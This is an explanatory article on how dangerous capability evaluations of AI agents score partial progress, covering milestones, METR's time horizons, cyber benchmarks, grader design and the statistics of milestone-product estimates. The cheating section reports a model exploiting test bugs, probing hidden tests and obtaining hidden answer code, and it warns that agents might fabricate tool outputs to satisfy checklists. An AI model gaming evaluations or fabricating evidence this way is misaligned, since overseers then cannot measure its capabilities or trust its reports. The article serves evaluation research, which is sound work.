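# Partial-progress measures in dangerous capability evaluations of AI agents

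## Why long dangerous tasks are scored by partial progress

Partial-progress measures record how far an AI agent got through a long task, even if it never finished. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools so it can take many actions towards a goal. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) calls the software around the model its scaffolding. The scaffolding prompts the model repeatedly and lets it act on its surroundings, for instance by running code or using a terminal.

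Evaluators need partial-progress measures most in dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could do something that would cause serious harm. Many of these harms require a long chain of actions. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give the examples of an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources, and note that agents rarely complete such tasks.

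Developers and governments use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the UK government commissioned, lists capability evaluations among the practices for managing AI risk, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The news site TechInformed, covering the same review, described the "if-then" commitments that developers' safety frameworks increasingly contain. These commitments set in advance a capability threshold and the safeguards that become mandatory once a model reaches it. An evaluator working under such a commitment often has to support the claim that the model is still below the threshold, and negative claims like this take a lot of evidence to support when they concern rare events.

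### Counting complete successes

The obvious test is to let the agent attempt the whole task several times, unaided, and measure the end-to-end success rate, which is the share of runs that reach the final goal. Højmark and colleagues note that if the true probability of success in one run is *p*, an evaluator needs 1/*p* runs on average to see a single success. For *p* = 1%, that means 100 runs.

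An agent that succeeds in 1% of runs averages one success per 100 runs, but there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 runs will include no successes. An evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and one success is still a poor basis for estimating the success rate.

Long tasks also make each run expensive. In an example evaluation protocol published in 2024, the research nonprofit METR advised giving each run a computing budget worth at least twice the human labor the task would need. The longest tasks in its suite typically took a person 128 hours. A hundred runs of one such task with full budgets would cost the same as 25,600 hours of skilled work, or about $2.6 million at an assumed $100 an hour. METR wanted its whole evaluation to cost no more than a few million dollars.

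### What ten failures rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs the task ten times and the agent fails every time. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)^10. The evaluator can reject any value of *p* that would make this record very unlikely, say less than 2.5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

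(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31.

Ten failures in ten runs are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%, at one-sided 97.5% confidence. If the true rate were above 31%, fewer than one in forty sets of ten runs would all fail. At 95% confidence, the upper bound drops only to 26%.

Ten runs is a realistic number. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind used ten per milestone in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the milestone methods Højmark and colleagues later analyzed. More runs lower the bound slowly, because even if every run fails, it shrinks only roughly as 3.7 divided by the number of runs. The bound is 3.6% after 100 failures with no successes, 1% after 368 and 0.1% after 3,688.

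The bound also covers only luck in the sampling. It assumes that the runs are independent, and that the agent in the test is as capable as any agent someone might later build from the same model. METR was worried about the second assumption, and much of its protocol covers elicitation, meaning the prompting, scaffolding and further training needed to bring out what a model can do. A model can fail all ten runs with a weak scaffold when it would often succeed with a better one, and repeating the runs with the weak scaffold won't show that the scaffold is the problem.

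### Bias and variance

The statistical terms bias and variance describe what is wrong with the end-to-end count and what might go wrong with its replacements. An estimator is a rule for turning results into an estimate. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate and the true value, and its variance is how widely its estimates scatter across repeated measurements.

The end-to-end count gives an unbiased estimate of *p*. Suppose *p* is again 1% and many evaluators each do ten runs. About 90% of them see no success and report a rate of 0%, about 9% see one success and report 10%, and a few see more. These reports average 1%, but no single evaluator reports a rate close to that.

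Højmark and colleagues found that estimates built from milestones vary less than end-to-end success counts, but tended to fall below the true success rate on realistic tasks. For safety decisions, underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. A precise estimate that is too low may do more harm than a result of zero successes in ten attempts, because it looks more trustworthy.

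### Milestones and their two uses

A milestone is an intermediate result that the evaluator checks for and records. In the experiments of Højmark and colleagues, for example, the agent had to submit answers at certain points, and the evaluators compared them with known solutions. A progress measure is any number meant to show how far a run got towards the final goal. The simplest is the number of milestones passed.

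The appeal of scoring partial progress is easiest to see in a hypothetical task with 20 equally hard steps, where one failure ends the run.

| Success rate at each step | Runs that finish the task | Average steps passed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |

An evaluator who ran each of these agents ten times would probably see no complete success from the first two. The improvement from 70% to 80% would not show in the final outcomes, and the later jump to 36% would look sudden. Højmark and colleagues explain that a single mistake can derail a long sequence, so slight improvements in the error rate can sharply increase overall success, and observers may mistake that increase for a newly emerged ability. The average number of steps passed, by contrast, rises with every row of the table, and ten runs are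 enough to detect the rise.

Milestones can be used descriptively, to record how far an agent got. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, recommends reporting partial progress alongside binary success so that results are easier to interpret and compare. Milestones also show where runs break down. An agent that always stalls at the same point needs different monitoring from one that fails at many different points.

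Evaluators also use milestones to estimate the probability of completing the whole task. Phuong and colleagues multiply the success rates of successive milestones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also works by stages, estimating how often a given group of attackers would succeed at a particular step if they had a model's help.

An average milestone score can describe well how far an agent gets but be a very bad estimate of how likely it is to finish the task. For example, two agents might attempt a task with ten milestones. The first passes the first five in every run and has never passed the sixth. The second completes all ten in half of its runs and fails at the start in the rest. Both average five milestones out of ten. The second agent's end-to-end success rate is 50%, while the first's may be zero or some small number that nobody has measured. Reading "five out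 of ten" as a 50% chance of success, or as halfway to danger, would be wrong for the first agent and right for the second only by accident.

### METR's case for a continuous measure

Evaluators have also wanted a graded score for the whole model. METR's 2024 protocol concerned autonomous systems that could carry out substantial harmful tasks without humans being the bottleneck. It required a "continuous and 'evenly-spaced' metric of dangerous capabilities" instead of a single threshold or indicator. METR argued that a continuous measure lets developers study how capability grows with computing power, forecast when it will reach a worrying level, and state how large a safety buffer remains.

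The buffer matters because evaluation comes before the action it is supposed to inform. A developer about to train a model with four times the effective computing power needs to know whether the next model will be safe to possess. Knowing only that the current model missed a pass mark helps little with that, because it doesn't show how close the model came.

METR built its score from separate tasks of increasing length. Level 0 tasks take a person 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks take 4 to about 15 minutes, and the lengths continue to grow by a factor of four per level up to level 6, where tasks take 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the seven averages to get *L*, and converts *L* into a "horizon" of 4^*L*/60 hours. One of METR's example agents succeeds on all the tasks at level 0, on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and on none above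 that. Its *L* is 3.34 and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. As a very conservative bound, METR judged that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a further fourfold scale-up.

This score gives credit across a ladder of different tasks, whereas milestones give credit within a single task. The reasoning behind both is much the same, and METR stated it most clearly when explaining why it averaged over runs instead of asking whether the agent *ever* succeeds. METR said the second rule has very high variance, though a critic might prefer it on the grounds that an agent that succeeds 10% of the time is already dangerous. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, so evaluations of the same model would often disagree, and a developer who disliked the result could run the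 test again.

METR also argued from the kind of tasks in its suite. Most were routine, and an agent would have to chain dozens of them together to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that completes each task only 10% of the time will almost never complete the chain. METR conceded that this argument does not apply to tasks such as building a biological weapon, where one success among many parallel attempts may be enough. For those tasks, the evaluator needs to know the small probability of success, and averaging does not make it easier to observe.

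The continuous measure came into wider use. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR turned it into the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Measuring this remained laborious and imprecise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs on each task, about a thousand in all, and one to two weeks of work per model. In May 2026 METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

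Very high success rates are also hard to measure, because failures are rare. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require around 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

Making a score's units equal is harder than making the score continuous. METR acknowledged in 2024 that human working time was not a great measure of difficulty for models, and that it had not tested its scoring scheme empirically. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though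 both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If Lewis is right, evaluators can still treat a rising score as a warning that a model is getting closer to a threshold, but they can't reliably tell from the remaining points how much more it must improve to get there.

### The same problem in chemistry

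Chemists who simulate molecules faced this difficulty long before anyone tested AI agents. A protein may stay near one stable shape for an enormous number of simulated steps and then switch to another very quickly, so an ordinary simulation can use up its computing budget without recording a switch. Chemists therefore look for a variable that tracks progress from the starting state to the final one, called a reaction coordinate, and use it to focus computation on configurations that are partway there. The coordinate they choose can be misleading, because two atoms may have moved halfway towards each other while the molecule is still almost certain to fall back. To test a coordinate, chemists compare it with the committor, the probability of reaching the final state before returning to the initial one. Højmark and colleagues suggested using methods from this research on rare events to evaluate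 agents. One technique they named, weighted ensemble sampling, comes from a 1996 paper by Huber and Kim on simulating how proteins bind to one another.

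## Defining milestones and turning them into a score

To score partial progress, an evaluator must decide who writes the milestones, how finely they divide the task, how a grader tells when a run has reached one, and how to combine the results into a number. Published tests differ on all four choices, and the same run can earn very different scores depending on them. Most of the designs come from cybersecurity tests and general tests of agents doing office or computer work.

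### Who sets the milestones

Evaluators usually define milestones from a known solution. For *AUTOPENBENCH*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) built 33 vulnerable computer systems for agents to attack, each hiding a flag, a string of text that proves the attack succeeded. They divided each task into intermediate steps and recorded the length of one efficient solution, noting that other solutions could be just as correct.

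In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took the checkpoints for ten hacking challenges from public writeups of how people solved them. They warn that a writeup may leave out steps, merge several into one, or describe only one of several workable routes. An agent that takes an unlisted route loses credit for real progress, which biases any estimate built on the milestones. They recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each route, although their own ten challenges had only one route each. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, uses attack trees in its *CyScenarioBench*. These are branching maps of the possible routes and what each step requires.

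An agent may also skip a milestone because it found a shortcut. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a training method that gives full credit for intermediate points the agent made obsolete by reaching later ones. Without a rule like this, an agent that finds a faster way through the task gets a lower score than one that takes every listed step.

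In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) used a language model to write a checklist for each task from its instructions and the program that decides whether it is complete. The model followed general rules, set by people, for what a valid checklist item looks like. This produced 713 items for 87 tasks. The researchers withheld the reference solution so that the checklist would not favor one way of doing the task, and they froze the checklist before anyone scored a run.

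Milestones can also come from the runs themselves. *MileGPO* (2026), another training method, identifies intermediate states in successful runs. It favors states that many successful runs share and that are followed by success more often than average. This avoids guessing in advance which steps matter, but it needs successful runs, and dangerous capability evaluations often have none.

### Scoring without a predefined route

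In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody knows a solution when the test begins. Agents attack real phones, databases and other systems in which Irregular has planted no weaknesses. Every model has the same goal and starting position, and proves success with a value hidden in the system, but it must find its own route. Irregular therefore can't list the steps beforehand or know for certain how hard a challenge is.

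Before any run, Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty with a score based on factors such as how much security scrutiny the system has already had, how strong its defenses are and how many weaknesses an attacker would probably have to combine. The scores sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands. After the runs, Irregular recalibrates the difficulty using the complete solutions, the partial progress and the routes that models found.

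Irregular places markers in the system to make partial progress visible. One marker is an app with a distinctive name on a phone that the agent can reach only through the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal. Automated checks confirm whatever can be verified from the system itself, and experts review the rest. Irregular credits partial progress separately from full solutions.

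Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this OpenAI model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. With so few solved, much of the information about the rest has to come from partial progress, which makes the recalibration hard to check from outside. A challenge on which no model makes progress may be extremely hard or may have no solution, and its estimated difficulty partly reflects which models have tried it. Irregular acknowledges that any single difficulty score may be wrong and judges capability by the whole set of challenges. It also warns against comparing a model tested in June with one tested in September, even on the same version of the benchmark, because weaknesses made public between the tests make the challenges easier.

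### How finely to cut the task

*AgentQuest* (2024) introduced the progress rate used in several later tests. It notes that a progress score is the same as the success rate when the only milestone is the final goal, and that more milestones show more precisely how far an agent got.

Gioacchini and colleagues define milestones at two levels. Command milestones are the specific actions a solution needs, such as identifying a service that the target machine runs. Stage milestones group these actions into phases: finding the target, getting in, detecting the weakness, exploiting it, reading the flag and submitting it. The progress rate is the number of command milestones reached divided by the total. The stages show where runs fail. On the 11 tasks based on real, publicly known vulnerabilities, the autonomous agent always found the target, but it completed the next stage, working out what was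 running there, only 55% of the time.

An agent's score depends on whether milestones are counted as commands or stages. One of the simplest tasks has eight command milestones in six stages, with two commands in each of the first two stages. An agent that completes those two stages, finding the target and getting in, and then stalls has a progress rate of 4/8, or 50%. Counting stages instead would give it 2/6, or 33%.

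Dividing a task into many small milestones gives more credit to the parts where the rubric's author sees many separate steps, and early steps are often the easiest. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of a maximum of 60 actions, then tended to get lost. The best of the ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. If the rubric had split the early exploration into more checkpoints, every model would have scored higher without being any closer to finishing.

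Gioacchini and colleagues' results show how poorly progress can track success across different kinds of task. Their autonomous agent, which used GPT-4o, solved three of six network tasks and reached an average of only 8% of the milestones in the other three. It solved none of four cryptography tasks, but reached 55% of their milestones. If each solved task counts as full progress, average progress is 54% on the network tasks and 55% on the cryptography tasks, while the success rates are 50% and zero. The sample is only ten tasks, but an evaluator who saw only the average progress would have no reason to think the agent was better at one kind of task than the other.

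### Detecting a milestone

The most dependable way to check a milestone is to inspect the state of the system directly. In the Minecraft tasks in *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a program checks, for example, whether the agent is carrying a required item or has entered a certain area. Such checks are easy to repeat and don't depend on how the agent describes its own work, but someone must express the milestone as a rule about the system's state.

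Many milestones leave evidence only in the log of the agent's actions, and reading logs is slow. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four people label 60 logs, with two people per log. The first logs often took several hours each, and later ones took just under an hour. The labels agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.819, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They then tried to automate the work, using one language model to summarize each log and another to judge the summary. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (which has the same scale as alpha), ranged from −0.33, worse than chance, to 0.72, depending on the pair of models. Kappa was negative for every pair that used one particular model for the summaries, however good the judge was. A poor summary can leave out evidence the judge needs, which a better judge can't recover.

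Gioacchini and colleagues gave GPT-4o the agent's log and one milestone at a time, asked it to find the step at which the agent had reached the milestone, and let people correct its mistakes. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) combines programmed checks with model judgments. In its benchmark, KNOWS, agents research a subject on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. A program can check whether a title is orange, while a model judges whether a picture suits the topic. In a sample of 100 checks, the automatic verdict matched an expert's 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. Preparing each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, including debugging the graders against a finished example.

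The grader also needs a rule for missing evidence. Qin and colleagues let their judge answer yes, no or abstain for each item, and calculated the score only from the items it could decide. When they counted every abstention as a failure, the gap between the average scores of successful and unsuccessful runs widened from 0.338 to 0.445. They rejected this apparent improvement because missing evidence in the log doesn't show that the agent failed.

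Their judge also made mistakes when evidence was present. They took items it had marked as satisfied and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to "no" or "abstain" in 78% of cases, so the other 22% kept their credit on false evidence.

### Combining the results

The simplest way to combine milestones into a score is to give each one the same weight. In KNOWS, tasks have checkpoints and each checkpoint has one or more steps, so Gill and colleagues had to choose what to count equally, and they report four scores. Suppose a task has four checkpoints with 1, 1, 2 and 6 steps, and an agent gets 1, 1, 1 and 0 of these steps right.

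| Score in KNOWS | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every step is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Average successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every step correct | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.50 |
| Average checkpoint fraction | Share of steps correct in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625 |
| Step fraction | Correct steps divided by all steps | 3/10 = 0.30 |

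The scores differ because they weight the checkpoints differently. The last checkpoint counts for 60% of the step fraction, because it contains six of the ten steps, but only 25% of each checkpoint average. A second agent that completed only the last checkpoint would score 0.25 on both checkpoint averages, well below the first agent, but 0.60 on the step fraction, twice the first agent's score. Gill and colleagues list the partial scores from strictest to loosest in the order of the table. That order holds for the two checkpoint averages, since the average checkpoint fraction can never fall below the share of whole checkpoints, but the step fraction can fall below both, as it does for the first agent.

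The choice of formula changed which agent ranked higher in the paper's results. Neither GPT-5.5, which worked from a text description of each page, nor Claude Opus 4.7, which also had screenshots, completed any tasks. GPT-5.5 completed more of the checkpoints, 20.6% to 16.7%, but Claude was slightly ahead on the average checkpoint fraction, 42.5% to 41.9%.

The best agent in the study, Perplexity's Comet browser, fully completed 2.7% of the tasks, although its average checkpoint fraction was 70%. Gill and colleagues judged one of its slide decks practically unusable because the layout was a mess, yet the deck earned an average checkpoint fraction of 0.54 and a step fraction of 0.59. The strictest partial score, the share of checkpoints completed in full, was 0.14 and gave the most realistic picture of that deck.

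An evaluator can also weight milestones by difficulty, for instance by the hours each would take a human. Such weighting matters when interpreting results from the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range. *UniClawBench* (2026) uses checkpoint weights that sum to 1.00, then applies fixed caps to the total score.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work in 55 fields, most often uses a stricter rule called gate-and-score. An output must pass a yes-or-no test, the gate, before the grader measures its quality. If it fails the gate, the whole task scores zero, however good the rest of the output is. In a machining task, the gate might be that the cutting tool doesn't collide with anything, and the quality score might be the accuracy of the finished part. Other tasks in the benchmark are scored by averaging a checklist or the scores of several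 files.

A gate stops an agent from collecting points for an unusable result, as Comet did with its slides, but it also gives a near miss the same score as a run that achieved nothing. An evaluator who needs early warning of a growing capability wants to see that difference, so a gate is better suited to judging whether an output is acceptable than to measuring how close the agent got.

Even with gates, average scores in Sun and colleagues' results were much higher than full-pass rates. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% on the easiest group of tasks and passed 38.1% of them. On the hardest group it averaged 11.2% and passed none. The researchers' own agent, built around the same model, averaged slightly more than Codex on the easiest tasks (67.4%) but passed fewer (32.8%). The difference in averages is close to the spread between repeated runs, so these results don't show which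 agent is better.

A score can also include the final outcome. Qin and colleagues add it to the checklist as one extra item. In one of their examples, the log supported all nine items but the saved file failed the official check, so the run scored 9/10 instead of 9/9. A failed run therefore can't get a perfect score, but it can still outscore a successful run that has some items marked as failed. *ProCredit* (2026), a training method, prevents this by adding a full point for success, so any successful run scores higher than all failed runs at the same task.

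Averaging over runs makes the score ambiguous again, even when every successful run outscores every failed one. Suppose partial completion and success are each worth up to one point. An agent that finishes the task in 30% of its runs and makes no progress in the rest averages 0.6 points. An agent that always completes 70% of the task but never finishes averages 0.7. The second agent ranks higher, which is the wrong order for a dangerous task because only the first agent can do it.

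### Agreement with human raters

Evaluators often defend a progress measure by showing that people agree with it. Ju and colleagues asked people to watch Claude Opus 4.6 attempt their Minecraft tasks and rate its performance on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4 when the agent had reached every milestone according to the programmed rules, and below 3 when it had reached none. They conclude that the milestones are a reliable proxy for human judgment.

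This is good evidence that the rules detect what they are supposed to detect, but much weaker evidence that a milestone score predicts completion. The raters judged how well a run had gone, not how likely an agent in that position was to finish. If the raters and the rules both give credit for the same easy early steps, they will agree but both be wrong about how close the agent is to finishing. Comparing runs that reached every milestone with runs that reached none also leaves out the runs in between, which are the ones for which an evaluator needs a progress measure.

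Other results in the same study show how much milestone scores and completion rates can differ. The tasks chain together up to four subtasks, some of which the instructions don't mention. As the chain grew from two subtasks to four, the share of milestones that Claude Opus 4.6 reached barely changed, from 56.7% to 53.4%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 32.7% to 12.3%. Across all chained tasks, GPT-5.4 reached more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43.4% against 40.9%) but completed fewer of the 553 tasks (42 against 54).

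Human raters can also miss the flaw that makes a run fail. Qin and colleagues gave raters the logs of 96 runs without telling them which had passed the official check. The raters gave the passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress and the failing runs 7.88. They couldn't always tell from the log what was wrong with the final file. They also agreed only moderately about overall progress, with an alpha of 0.466.

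In the same study, checklist scores separated passing runs from failing ones somewhat better than a model's single overall judgment did, but not well. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing run, the checklist scored the passing run higher about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 62% for the overall judgment and 50% for chance. These scores cover finished runs, so the comparison tests only whether the score matches an outcome that has already happened. To test prediction, an evaluator would have to take runs with the same score partway through and count how many went on to pass.

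### Milestones reached by cheating

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. METR (2026) found this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

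METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, and the result depended almost entirely on what it did with the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

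METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work that nobody saw it do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more.

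METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Whether a shortcut is cheating depends on the rules of the task. FrontierCyber is meant to find unexpected routes into a system, and one that really reaches the goal counts as a solution. In METR's software tasks, breaking into the grader counts as a failure, although it may be evidence about the model's hacking ability.

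METR scored whole tasks, but with milestones the same problem can arise at more points in a run. If an agent cheats to pass the third milestone and then completes the fourth and fifth honestly, the evaluator has to decide whether the later passes count, since the agent might never have reached them without cheating. Qin and colleagues expect further problems if developers use checklist scores to train agents. Each item is a small, explicit target, and an agent could learn to satisfy its wording with log entries, such as fabricated tool outputs, without doing the work.

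## Multiplying milestone success rates to estimate the whole task

Phuong and colleagues' milestone method estimates an agent's chance of completing a task by multiplying its success rates at successive milestones. For a task with *n* milestones, Højmark and colleagues write the product as

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone once the agent has passed the first, and the last milestone is the completed task. To measure each factor, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already passed the earlier milestones, lets it attempt the next one, and counts how often it succeeds.

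For example, an agent might pass the first milestone in 40 of 100 runs, the second in 20 of 100 runs that start just after the first, and the third in 10 of 100 runs that start just after the second. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.8%. Engineers use a similar technique, called subset simulation, to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail. Multilevel splitting uses the same idea.

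The formula requires every milestone to be necessary and the agent to pass them in the listed order. If both are true and the prepared starting points resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself, the product equals the true success rate. If an agent can finish without passing some milestone, or by passing them in another order, the product is only the probability of finishing by the listed route, which can't be higher than the true success rate and may be much lower. The product can therefore be an upper limit on the success rate only if there is no other way to finish.

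### Why the product varies less

In 100 full attempts by the agent above, about 40 would reach the second milestone and only 8 the third, so the hardest step would get the fewest trials. The milestone method gives each step 100 trials, even if the agent would rarely have reached that step unaided.

Højmark and colleagues show that this almost always reduces the variance. With *N* full runs and a true success rate *p*, the variance of the end-to-end estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. If *N* runs start at each milestone and the milestone success rates are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the variance of the product is approximately

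(*p*²/*N*) × [(1/*p*₁ − 1) + (1/*p*₂ − 1) + … + (1/*p*ₙ − 1)].

The sum in brackets is never larger than 1/*p* − 1, so the product never has the higher variance. The conclusion also holds with the small terms that the formula omits. The two variances are equal if the agent is certain to pass all but one of the milestones, because dividing the task then adds no information.

For the agent with the 0.8% success rate, the end-to-end estimate has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. The product of the milestone success rates has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The milestone method uses 300 runs here instead of 100, but each run covers only one part of the task, so the total cost may be about the same.

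### When the agent passes nothing

With the simple formula, one milestone that the agent never passes makes the estimate for the whole task zero. Phuong and colleagues avoided this with a Bayesian version. They began by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone, then updated that assumption with the results. If the agent fails a milestone in all ten runs, the mean estimate of its success rate there is 1/12.

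This can produce very low upper limits from very few runs. In their "Implement paper" task, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at all four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the reported 97.5% upper limit on the chance of completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a limit of 8.8%, more than 200 times higher.

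The difference comes from the assumption that the agent must pass all four milestones. Neither model passed any of them, so the runs contain no evidence about what the agent does after a success. If a model had made progress in a way not on the list, the evaluators would have recorded a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues caution that the four milestones may not be the only route to the goal. Their statistical guarantees for this kind of record hold only if there is no other route and the agent can't skip a milestone.

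The number of milestones also affects the Bayesian estimate before anyone runs the agent. If every success rate is assumed equally likely at each milestone, the average starting estimate for the whole task is 1/16 with four milestones and 1/256 with eight. An evaluator who divides the same task more finely starts from a much lower estimate of the danger. Many attempts would outweigh this starting assumption, but after ten failures at each milestone it still has a lot of influence.

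### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues checked the milestone method on tasks that an agent could complete fairly often, so that they could compare the estimate with the observed success rate. The ten tasks involved running code, using a terminal, and solving logic and math problems. They adapted four from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

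Each task got 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone. A run that started at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one, and could use only as many messages as that run had remaining. Phuong and colleagues had used starting points written by people. Continuing the agent's own runs made the test more favorable to the method, because the agent faced situations it had produced itself.

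The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the correct answer for every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Outcome grading required only the correct final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper limit | Success, strict grading | Success, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
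| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
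| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the method did well. The estimates averaged 44% and the observed success rates 46%, and only the agent script task had an observed rate outside its 97.5% interval. That miss may be due to chance, since it depends on a single success. An agent with a true success rate of 0.3%, the upper limit of the interval, would succeed at least once in 100 runs about 26% of the time.

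Under outcome grading, the average success rate was 58%. The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the observed rate was above the interval. The rates for marathon pace and Collatz sequence were less than two percentage points above their upper limits, and another hundred runs might have put them below. Those for scavenger hunt and freon volume were about 30 and 26 points above theirs, which is far too much to attribute to chance.

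Both grades come from the same runs, so the gap between them measures how often the agent succeeded in a way the method rules out. On the freon task, the agent reached the right answer in 33 of 100 runs without submitting all the milestones correctly and in order. The scavenger hunt also had 33 such runs, and food sales had 22.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the low estimates to successful routes that the milestones leave out. Part of the underestimate may also come from strict grading, which fails runs where the agent worked out an intermediate answer but submitted it wrongly. The published success rates don't separate these runs from ones that took a different route. Both kinds affect the final estimate in the same way, because the agent finished the task but the milestone method counted the run as a failure.

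### Unlisted routes and reordered steps

A made-up example shows how an unlisted route lowers the estimate. Half of an agent's runs take the listed route, which has three milestones, and the agent passes each with probability 0.5. The other half take an unlisted route and succeed 30% of the time.

An evaluator starting from the beginning sees the agent pass the first milestone in 25% of runs, because half the runs take the listed route and half of those pass. The agent then passes each remaining milestone half the time. The milestone estimate is

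0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

The true success rate includes both routes:

(0.5 × 0.5³) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.0625 + 0.15 = 0.2125.

The agent completes the task in about 21% of runs, but multiplying its milestone success rates gives an estimate of 6%. With 100 runs per milestone, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for an estimate from 100 full runs. The milestone estimate is about three times as precise, but it is 15 points too low. More runs would make the evaluator more confident in the estimate without correcting this error.

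In this example the estimate is too low by a factor of 3.4, but the factor could be arbitrarily large. If the agent could never pass the third milestone, the estimate would fall to zero while the true success rate was still 15%. An evaluator running the whole task would soon see successes at that rate. But if both routes were a thousand times less likely to succeed, a hundred full runs would probably produce no successes, and the evaluator would have no sign that the milestone estimate had missed most of the risk.

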